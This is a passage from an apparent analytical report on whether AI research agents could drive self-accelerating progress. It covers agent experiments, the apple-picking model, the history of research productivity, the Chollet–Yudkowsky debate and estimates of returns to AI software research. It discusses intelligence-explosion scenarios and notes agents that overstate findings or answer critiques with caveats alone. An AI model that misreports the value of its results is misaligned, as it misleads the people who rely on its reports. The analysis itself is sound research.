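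Identical copies have the same blind spots, and even different models can produce the same ideas. Prime Intellect ran 18 models from several companies on the same contest, without internet access, and nearly all of them came up with the same winning ideas. None invented a fundamentally new method. In the two-week experiment, Prime Intellect had also tried requiring every idea to pass a check for novelty. The agents produced many ideas that passed, but none of these improved on the starting point.

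Copies should avoid some of the duplication penalty among human researchers, which *Does AI speed up research?* attributes partly to differences in talent. The best researchers are far more productive than the rest, so a laboratory that doubles its staff mostly adds weaker ones. A company that copies its best AI researcher gets another one just as good. A λ estimated from human research could therefore be too low for AI. It could also be too high if copies repeat each other's ideas more than people do.

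### Can copies share what they learn?

Copies can read each other's notes at once, whereas members of a human laboratory take years to pass on what they know. Epoch AI argues that millions of digital workers could acquire missing skills very quickly if they learned from their work and pooled the results. Copies can also specialise. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for analysing scientific data in which some agents read papers and others analyse data. All of them report to a shared record, which the system reads before it assigns the next tasks. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, and the shared record lets the system go through about eight times as many rounds of work as earlier systems.

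Exchanging notes helps agents less than sharing all their knowledge would. Partway through Prime Intellect's two-week experiment, each agent wrote down its most promising directions for the other. Codex then cut the training steps it needed from 3,296 to 3,205, but Claude Code had already reached 3,100. The agents also didn't reliably check for new ideas from human contestants. Claude Code found one of its most useful methods only because Prime Intellect's staff had restarted it.

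There is also evidence that taking notes does not always make models better at a task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which three leading models played a complex board game 30 times, wrote down what they had learned after each attempt, and did not improve. Copies can exchange information instantly, but that helps only if they can use it.

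### More money for the same model

Several experiments have given AI agents more time or money and measured how their findings grew. METR (2026) did this in July with the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest that Prime Intellect also used. In METR's version, contestants try to train a small model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

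METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the amount it can spend before a person becomes the better investment. To find it, METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, it estimated that each 1% reduction in training time took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The same amount of human work therefore kept cutting training time by about the same percentage, which is exponential progress. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

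METR then gave six models one run each, with up to $10,000, five days and 32 chips. They all started from the record training time of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. All the human work on the contest since it began would have cost about $250,000.

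The newer models' results kept improving with more spending, but each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain. If raising an agent's budget from $1,000 to $2,000 brings a certain improvement, the next improvement of that size costs another $2,000 and the one after that another $4,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on them, but a cheaper set-up would probably not have raised the maximum speed-up.

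The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be only $120 if people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, but $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The agents' curves flatten regardless of this estimate, though perhaps somewhat more than they would on a fresh problem, because other AI systems had already contributed to the record from which METR started. METR tested agents working alone, and people with AI help might do better than either agents or people alone.

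### Picking the low apples

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both at METR, had already proposed an explanation for this pattern. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), they compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. An AI agent is like a short robot, which picks quickly but can reach only the low apples. If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

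share of apples left = *h* · e^(−*pP* − *qQ*) + (1 − *h*) · e^(−*pP*)

where *P* and *Q* are the amounts spent on people and robots, and *p* and *q* are how quickly each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high apples, which only people can. However much a company spends on robots, the second term doesn't shrink.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples and the robot can reach 300 of them (the numbers here are invented). Each week the robot picks half of the apples left within its reach, while a person at an identical tree picks 5% of all the apples left. After one week the robot has 150 apples and the person has 50. The robot has 225 after two weeks and about 260 after three, but the person overtakes it in the seventh week. Two robots sharing a tree would pick 225 apples in a week, the same number one robot picks in two weeks. Cunningham and Shetty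 write that "two agents are not as good as two humans".

The apple-picking model implies a harsher limit than the duplication penalty. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many copies make discoveries 3.2 times as fast for as long as they work. In the apple-picking model, they finish the low apples sooner and then have nothing to do. Each new AI model brings a one-time jump, after which people continue at their old percentage rate from a better starting point. If companies release better models often enough, the jumps could blend into smooth progress. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by between a week and about a month of professional work.

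The model predicts that a taller robot will pick apples that a shorter one could never reach, however long it worked. Prime Intellect's test of 18 AI models, some newer than those METR tested, largely supports this. The aim was to use as few training steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Prime Intellect usually ran each model several times and gave the most promising run more time, up to almost nine days.

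| Model | Best result after one day | Final result | Days | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |

Every model in the table slowed down after the first day. Fable 5 got further in one day than GPT-5.6 Sol did in six, so a better model helped more than extra time. But the improvements did not stop as suddenly as the apple-picking model predicts. Fable 5 saved as many steps in the following week or so as on its first day, and ended up more than 80% of the way to the human record. Prime Intellect found that the stronger models succeeded largely by running better experiments: they repeated borderline tests and retried ideas that had failed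 earlier, since a change that did nothing in one version sometimes helped in another. This gives them more to test after the obvious improvements have run out.

### Findings that rise in a straight line

Kosmos seems to show no such slowdown. A scientist gives it a dataset and a question, and it works for up to 12 hours in cycles of up to ten tasks each. Mitchener and colleagues asked seven academic groups to judge its results after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. The number of findings the groups considered valuable rose linearly with the number of cycles.

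The groups also estimated that a full run of 20 cycles would have taken them about six months, only about twice as long as the work from the first five cycles. If the number of findings quadrupled along with the number of cycles, the average finding over the full run represented about half as much human effort as the average over the first five cycles. The number of findings can therefore grow steadily while returns diminish, if later findings are smaller.

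The evidence is also limited because the groups were collaborators on the project and nobody tested more than 20 cycles. Outside experts checked 102 statements from three of the reports and found 79% accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted the results. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to present statistically significant results as scientifically valuable when they are not. Experts need time to pick out the valuable findings, so ten times as much output would mean about ten times as much to check. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

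The difference between Kosmos and the nanoGPT agents may come from their tasks. Kosmos explores a rich dataset and can move on to a new question after each finding. The nanoGPT agents all try to improve a single number that dozens of people have been improving for two years. Separate runs of Kosmos on the same data may also find different things. That makes any one run less reliable, but parallel copies would then duplicate less of each other's work.

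### When agents stop before the money runs out

Both kinds of experiment give the agent a well-defined job. Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to what a researcher does. They took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about how the personas of language models are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and more money for experiments. The original researchers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

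They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dismissed six approaches in the first 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that none could work. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out the main flaws, but the agents responded by adding caveats.

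Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that more time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws. Earlier trials with less reasoning at each step had gone worse, so more reasoning did help. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

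Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The team could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic limits its abilities in AI research. Nor do they know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of it comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without the judgment they lacked in this study.

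### Do the findings improve the next model?

All these experiments measure how much more a fixed model finds when it gets more time or money. Cunningham and colleagues treat inference compute and model capability as separate inputs to AI research, and the experiments vary only the first within each run. The feedback loop depends on whether the findings make the next model a better researcher. Progress could accelerate even if the curve flattens for every fixed model, as long as each model's findings help to produce a sufficiently better successor. Progress could also be linear with a curve that never flattens if the findings don't help to build better models, as with what Kosmos discovered about ageing neurons in mice.

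Cunningham and Shetty extend the apple-picking model to include this step by letting the robot grow taller as people and robots pick more apples. If people stop contributing, progress sustains itself only where the apples are so dense that each extra centimetre of height brings enough new ones within reach to make the next robot more than a centimetre taller. They expect agents to find more low apples in improving a model's instructions and tools than in the initial training of large models, but they do not estimate how dense the apples are.

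To measure this, a company could train two versions of its next model, one with the improvements the previous model found and one without, and give both the same research budget. None of these studies did so, but the nanoGPT contest gives some idea of which findings are useful elsewhere. In October 2024, human contestants developed Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal values during training. It cut the contest's training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. When METR showed the contest's maintainer what its agents had found, he estimated that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, but he described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for improving other models.

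## Has past science grown linearly or exponentially?

Experiments with AI agents last days or weeks, but research effort in human science has grown exponentially for centuries. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet cites estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew roughly tenfold every 50 years. If φ were 1, the percentage growth rate of knowledge would have risen as the number of scientists grew. For progress to stay linear, discoveries would have to become harder fast enough to offset the added scientists. Whether past progress was linear or exponential is therefore evidence about φ, but the answer depends on how progress is measured.

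### Papers, phrases and citations

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the best-known case for exponential growth in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He counted journals, papers and scientists and found that their numbers had been doubling roughly every 10 to 15 years. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) cites similar estimates, with the yearly number of articles growing by 5% to 9%, or doubling about every 8 to 14 years. But if each scientist writes about the same number of papers over a career, counting papers amounts to counting scientists, which measures research effort and reveals little about discovery.

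The philosopher Nicholas Rescher separated first-rate results from routine ones. His law of logarithmic returns holds that the number of first-rate results, *F*, grows with the logarithm of total effort, *E*:

*F* = *k* · log *E*

where *k* is a constant. If raising the total from 1,000 papers to 10,000 brings ten first-rate results, the next ten require a total of 100,000. When effort grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so first-rate results arrive at a constant rate. To test the law, someone has to decide which results are first-rate. If people reserve that rank for a few results in each generation, the count will stay flat whatever scientists discover.

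Milojević devised a measure that needs no such ranking. She took the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the oldest from the 1880s, and split them into phrases such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", each of which stands for a concept. She then counted the different phrases in batches of 10,000 phrases, each drawn from about 3,000 articles. Because the batches are the same size, a year with more papers doesn't automatically score higher. Over the whole period, the number of papers grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the number of different phrases per batch grew only by a factor of a few.

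Milojević calls this growth linear, though it came in phases. In physics, variety grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers had stalled. During the Second World War, the number of papers fell to a fifth of its earlier level, but variety did not fall. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) describes the same result as ideas growing with the logarithm of the number of papers. This is Rescher's law, but counting phrases instead of first-rate results.

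Her measure could hardly have shown exponential growth, though. The number of different phrases in a batch of 10,000 can't exceed 10,000. It also measures how many topics scientists are working on at one time, so it misses the knowledge a field gains by answering the same questions more precisely. Her count for physics barely rises in the first decades of the twentieth century, when physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics. She explains that her physics articles all come from American journals, while most of the founders of these theories worked and published in Europe.

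Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, measured knowledge using the citations among 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, and among 7.6 million patents. Their index is the difference between two entropies, which are measures of uncertainty. One ignores how the papers build on each other and the other takes it into account, so the difference shows how much uncertainty the structure removes. The index rose in a nearly straight line while the number of papers grew exponentially. The slope sometimes changed, often around a major breakthrough, and Kang and colleagues suspect that people who see an explosion of knowledge are looking at these short bursts of faster growth.

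The choice of unit again explains part of the result. Entropy is logarithmic, and the entropy of a network of *N* papers can't exceed log₂ *N* bits. If *N* doubles every 15 years, this limit rises linearly, by one bit every 15 years. The index therefore could not have grown exponentially for long, whatever scientists discovered.

Kang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use the index. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long each had stayed open. This fits steady progress, but the test leaves out unproved conjectures and doesn't measure how many proofs mathematicians complete each year. The data also end before AI systems began to prove famous conjectures.

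### More researchers for the same growth

Technologies measured in natural units, such as transistors per chip or bushels per acre, avoid some of these problems. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared the yearly percentage growth of several such technologies with research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Growth divided by effort gives research productivity, which is constant in Romer's equation.

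The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown 35% a year. In a study published in 2020, Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The factor is 8 with the narrowest count of relevant research across the industry and about 350 if one counts only Intel and AMD, but research productivity falls with every count.

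Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort grew much faster, by a factor of 3 to about 25 between 1969 and 2009, depending on the crop and which research one includes. Cotton is an exception, because its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year if one includes research on pesticides and other crop protection. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy points out that research spending on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods, so these crops fit the pattern less clearly than corn and soybeans.

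Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in medicine by comparing the fall in deaths from a disease with the number of publications or clinical trials about it. For heart disease, productivity fell by 3.7% a year when they counted publications and by 7.2% when they counted trials. For cancer as a whole, it fell by 0.6% and 5.7%, so the estimate depends heavily on which input is counted. In some cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then began to fall. The number of new drugs per unit of research effort halved about every 20 years.

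These declines might not matter if scientists kept opening new fields as progress in the old ones slowed. So Bloom and colleagues did the same calculation for the whole US economy, where gains from new fields should also show up. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while economic growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. They acknowledge that inventing new kinds of product may be as easy as ever if the number of people doing it has not grown, but they think this is unlikely.

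Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) argues that such declines should be no surprise. One man discovered phosphorus in the 1670s by examining his own urine. Scientists needed a particle accelerator, a custom-made isotope of calcium and a worldwide team of theorists to find element 117, which lasted a few milliseconds. On this view, we should expect exponentially growing effort to produce constant progress in any science.

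Each decline implies a value of φ. If λ is 1, φ is 1 minus the ratio of the yearly fall in research productivity to the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, 7% divided by 35% is 0.2, so φ is 0.8. The table gives φ and the returns to research, r, for five cases. The crop figures include research on crop protection.

| Technology | Period | Research productivity halves every | φ if λ = 1 | r |
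|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 10 years | 0.8 | 5 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 21 years | −2.7 | 0.27 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 16 years | −2.8 | 0.26 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 11 years | −3.5 | 0.22 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 13 years | −2.4 | 0.29 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, yet chips have by far the highest r. Each time research effort doubled, the number of transistors doubled about five times. Productivity fell quickly because chip companies increased their research very fast and so used up opportunities sooner. If λ is below 1, duplicated work explains part of the decline, so φ is higher than in the table, but r stays about the same.

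Diminishing returns in research only mean that φ is below 1, and a closed feedback loop can still accelerate if r is above 1. Sceptics sometimes treat falling research productivity as proof that such a loop must die out. From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* argues that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns, and concludes that the probability of runaway self-improvement is far below 0.01%. For chips, however, r was 5, and Forethought has applied the same kind of measurement to AI software.

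### Constant amounts or constant percentages?

Bloom and colleagues define a steady flow of ideas as steady percentage growth. They admit that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the study, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. If corn yields rise by two bushels an acre every year, the percentage growth rate falls even though the annual gain stays the same.

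The economist Thomas Philippon thinks productivity grows linearly. His paper *Additive Growth* (2022) studies total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital can't explain, which economists use as a measure of technology. If US productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 every year. That was growth of about 2.5% a year at first, but only about 1.2% once productivity had doubled 40 years later. Many economists see this as a slowdown, but Philippon thinks they were wrong to expect exponential growth.

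To test this, he fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data from 1947 to 1983. Both fitted those years equally well, but the straight line predicted the years from 1984 to 2019 much better. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries over 129 years, and the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached the same conclusion for the United States using a statistical method that initially gave the linear model a low probability.

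The straight lines sometimes get steeper. In the United States, Philippon finds one such change in 130 years, around 1930, after factories and homes had widely adopted electricity. In Britain, where he used income per person for the earlier period, he finds one in the late 1600s and another around 1830. He links these changes to technologies with uses throughout the economy. If AI is another such technology and the pattern holds, it would make the line steeper but still straight, as the sceptics expect.

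However, a series of ever steeper lines looks much like a curve over a long enough period. One participant in the online debate *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique which found that exponentials fit longer-run data better in a fair comparison. According to the critique, the straight line fits recent data better mainly because of how each model treats random errors. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the changes in slope to come closer together or grow larger, and three changes in two countries are too few to show whether they do.

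Philippon also reports that Alexey Guzey and colleagues found that Bloom's conclusion depends on how productivity is measured. For the US economy, though, research productivity declines whether growth is measured in amounts or percentages, and only the size of the decline differs. If productivity rose by the same amount every year while research effort grew 23-fold, each researcher ended up adding one twenty-third as much per year as at the start.

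Linear growth from exponentially growing research effort would require φ to keep falling, so no single value of φ can produce it. Research effort in Bloom's data grew by 4.3% a year. For the yearly gain in productivity to stay constant, rising difficulty has to cancel out all of that growth, so with λ at 1, φ equals −4.3% divided by the growth rate of productivity. That gives about −1.7 in 1947, when productivity was growing by 2.5% a year, and −3.4 forty years later, when it was growing half as fast.

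### Self-improvement with the same brains

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that science may be the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, because discoveries give scientists better ideas and tools for making the next ones. Yet he saw only linear progress in science. By his estimate, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and mathematics was not moving significantly faster than in 1920. He added that as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work on narrower questions.

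He expected AI to become one more tool in this system. He thought people solve problems mainly with what they have built outside their heads, such as books, computers and mathematics. Those tools have long been improving, so in his view the loop was already running and better brains would not change its character. He wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly agreed that recent science has been linear, but blamed this on the way people organise research. He argued that human groups combine their intelligence poorly, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. A single AI, he suggested, might not have that problem.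 He also rejected Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, since the world economy has done so despite its bottlenecks.

They disagree most about brains. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast, and who could use computers but not do new experiments in physics or biology. To keep up with their thinking, they would have to run smaller AI experiments that finished sooner and needed less computing power. He guessed that progress might therefore be only 50 times as fast, but he could not see how it would stay the same. If he is right, brains are a bottleneck, and the history of science does not show what happens when they improve.

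Yudkowsky had already made this argument in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which points out that people made all the technological progress in history with essentially the same brain. Farming, science and computers each made further progress easier, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge the human brain, speed up its neurons or improve its basic algorithms. An AI could make all three changes to itself. Yudkowsky argues that the two-year doubling time for transistors depends on the speed of human engineers, so faster engineers should shorten it.

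The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how extrapolating from past growth can fail. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and each time the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches. Each neutron now led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and their number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier curves would have expected another plateau, but Fermi expected the growth to continue because he had calculated how neutrons multiply. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same calculation for AI, and he doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium.

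Yudkowsky looks to evolution for evidence about better brains. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and, he argues, get far more than four times as much practical use out of their intelligence. Evolution also didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that improving a brain doesn't become exponentially harder. But Yudkowsky calls this summary of evolution incredibly oversimplified, and different things may be difficult for evolution and for engineers. The comparison with chimpanzees also partly supports Chollet, because people owe much of their advantage to the knowledge and tools that earlier generations left them.

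Yudkowsky also gives counterexamples, such as a chess program whose rating rises only linearly when it runs on exponentially faster computers. He concludes that no single law covers all investments in intelligence, and that researchers should model the causes of each case instead of choosing the historical curve that suits their view.

### What the record implies for φ

Every φ calculated from Bloom's figures is below 1, except for cotton on one measure. A constant number of human researchers has therefore not been enough to sustain exponential growth. The values in the table vary widely, from 0.8 for chips to −3.5 for corn. The straight-line measures of science as a whole can't narrow this range, because their units rule out lasting exponential growth.

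These values also reflect how hard problems became for people. Part of that difficulty is the growing amount that researchers must learn, a burden Aghion and colleagues thought AI might escape. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence of this burden among inventors, who file their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams than they used to.

History provides an estimate of r but not of loop strength, which is how much each improvement in a technology adds to research effort. Research effort grew mainly because companies and governments hired more people, and better chips or corn did little to make those people more intelligent. With AI researchers, each improvement could add to research effort directly. At the historical r for chips, progress would accelerate if each doubling of the technology raised research effort by more than 15%. At the r for the US economy, each doubling would have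 to raise research effort more than tenfold.

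## Are improvements to AI getting harder to find too quickly?

For past technologies, the returns to research, r, ranged from 0.22 for corn yields to 5 for computer chips. If AI did all of its own research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 1.

Researchers estimate r for AI as they do for other technologies, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use continuous growth rates, so a quantity that triples every year grows at a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is 1.10 divided by 0.69, or 1.6. If effort has to grow ninefold for efficiency to triple, r is 0.5. The ratio equals r only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. If research effort has recently started to grow faster, efficiency growth hasn't caught up yet, so the ratio underestimates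 r.

Research effort is hard to measure because it combines people with computing power. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these two inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. This works if companies spend their budgets well, so that the last dollar spent on salaries produces as much progress as the last dollar spent on computing power. Growing an input by 1% then adds twice as much to research effort if that input takes up twice as much of the budget. AI companies don't publish these shares, so outsiders have to guess them.

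### Estimates on both sides of 1

The debate over r for AI starts from estimates that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made in 2024 for several kinds of software, which Forethought summarised a year later. Training efficiency for image recognition doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field gave a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

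| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |

Forethought considered image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI and thought r was probably above 1. It acknowledged, however, that the image recognition figure measures training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently finished systems run. Efficiency measures also leave out new abilities, such as holding a useful conversation, which developers trained GPT-3.5 to do when they turned it into ChatGPT. Forethought thinks such gains matter more than efficiency, in which case r is higher than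 the table suggests.

In 2025, Ho and a colleague estimated r for language models and showed how much the answer depends on the measure of effort. Counting published papers gave a central estimate above 1. They then tried the inputs of a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew at a rate of 1.3, or 3.7 times a year, and its staff at a rate of 0.85, or 2.3 times a year. They guessed that two thirds of research spending went on computing power, so effort grew at

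0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Algorithmic efficiency grew at about 1.1, which puts r at 0.96.

Neither measure of effort is good. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of language models that came from image recognition. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the university research that the company used. University research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. If total effort grew at 0.8 instead of 1.15, r would be 1.4. The measure of progress is also weak, because Ho and his colleague had only an average growth rate and had to assume that progress was steady. Reasoning models may have sped progress up.

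They also objected to using any of these estimates to predict an explosion. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the computing power for experiments stayed fixed, only a third of the inputs would grow. On the simplest assumption about how people and computing power combine, this divides every estimate by three and puts all of them below 1. Whether the reduction should be this large depends on how well more thinking can make up for scarce experiments.

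The equation may also fail when the research workforce grows a thousandfold in a few years, because economists designed it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and his colleague therefore called for experiments instead of more statistics. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and see how much each team discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

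### Three times a year or ten?

For language models, most estimates of r assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Forethought assumed slightly faster progress, with efficiency doubling every six months, or fourfold a year. In a post for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho argued that even this was too low. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Much of the difference arises because the threefold estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, while Ho also counted later training, such as practice at reasoning.

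Ho compared several earlier estimates, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year and error bars from 1.1 to 300. Researchers use two methods, and both have too little data. In one, they pick a level of ability and track how the computing power needed to reach it changes over time. With so few models to compare, this can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold improvement.

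The other method fits a statistical model to training compute, ability and release date. Ho had used it for the threefold estimate, assuming that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Companies also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. As a rough check, Ho compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model trained with the same amount of computing power. The newer model's much higher score on a test of general knowledge implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year.

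Changing the estimate of yearly progress from 3-fold to 10-fold raises r by a factor of ln 10 divided by ln 3, or 2.1, if growth in research effort stays the same, because r depends on the logarithm of yearly progress. Ho wrote that the increase should be several-fold. Even 2.1 may be too high because, as Ho notes, progress may have sped up only recently, with the growth of later training. If so, the tenfold figure has to be paired with recent growth in research effort, which may also have been faster.

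A tenfold yearly gain amounts to a factor of about a million over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explain most of the gain. Developers once trained on raw text from the web, but they now filter it heavily and add text written by other models. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Some of the remaining gain comes from methods that help only in large training runs.

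Training a model to learn from a larger one, known as distillation, can save a great deal of computing power. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and used 3% as much computing power for training, not counting the computing power used to train the larger model. Distillation can therefore make software progress look faster than it is for a company at the frontier, which may have no better model to learn from.

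Spending on data is a form of research effort, so if it has grown faster than staff and computing power, estimates of r that leave it out are too high. But AI may be able to do the work of improving data too. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text was probably a one-time gain, but that companies could keep expanding the data for later training and have AI produce more of it. Ho suggests that better practice tasks alone might be enough for an explosion. His research still made him think an explosion less likely, mainly because some gains depend on larger training runs, but he gave about a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year.

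### What one more ECI point has to deliver

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if research effort grows in step with AI software. People still do much of the work, so Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the whole loop in September 2026. They multiplied r by how much algorithmic efficiency adds to AI capability and by how much capability adds to research effort.

They put r at 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The efficiency figure was the older estimate. They based the effort figure on staff at the leading companies, which had grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing power, which had grown about 3.3-fold a year.

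They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, 1% more training compute is associated with a score about 0.065 points higher, and a doubling with about 4.5 points. They express this as an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that a percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as the same percentage increase in compute, so one more ECI point requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

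When r is 1, a 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher also adds 15% to research effort, the next point takes as long as the last. If it adds more, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed this test for acceleration if switching to it had raised research productivity by more than 15%.

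Nobody has measured how much one ECI point adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, the increase was about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4.

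Since 9% is less than 15%, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration over this period. Its strength was about 0.6, so it would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold of 1.

### What would reverse the result?

The result depends heavily on the speed of software progress. The table varies only the first column and keeps the original calculation's assumptions that research effort triples every year and that each ECI point adds 9% to it.

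| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 24% | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 12% | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |
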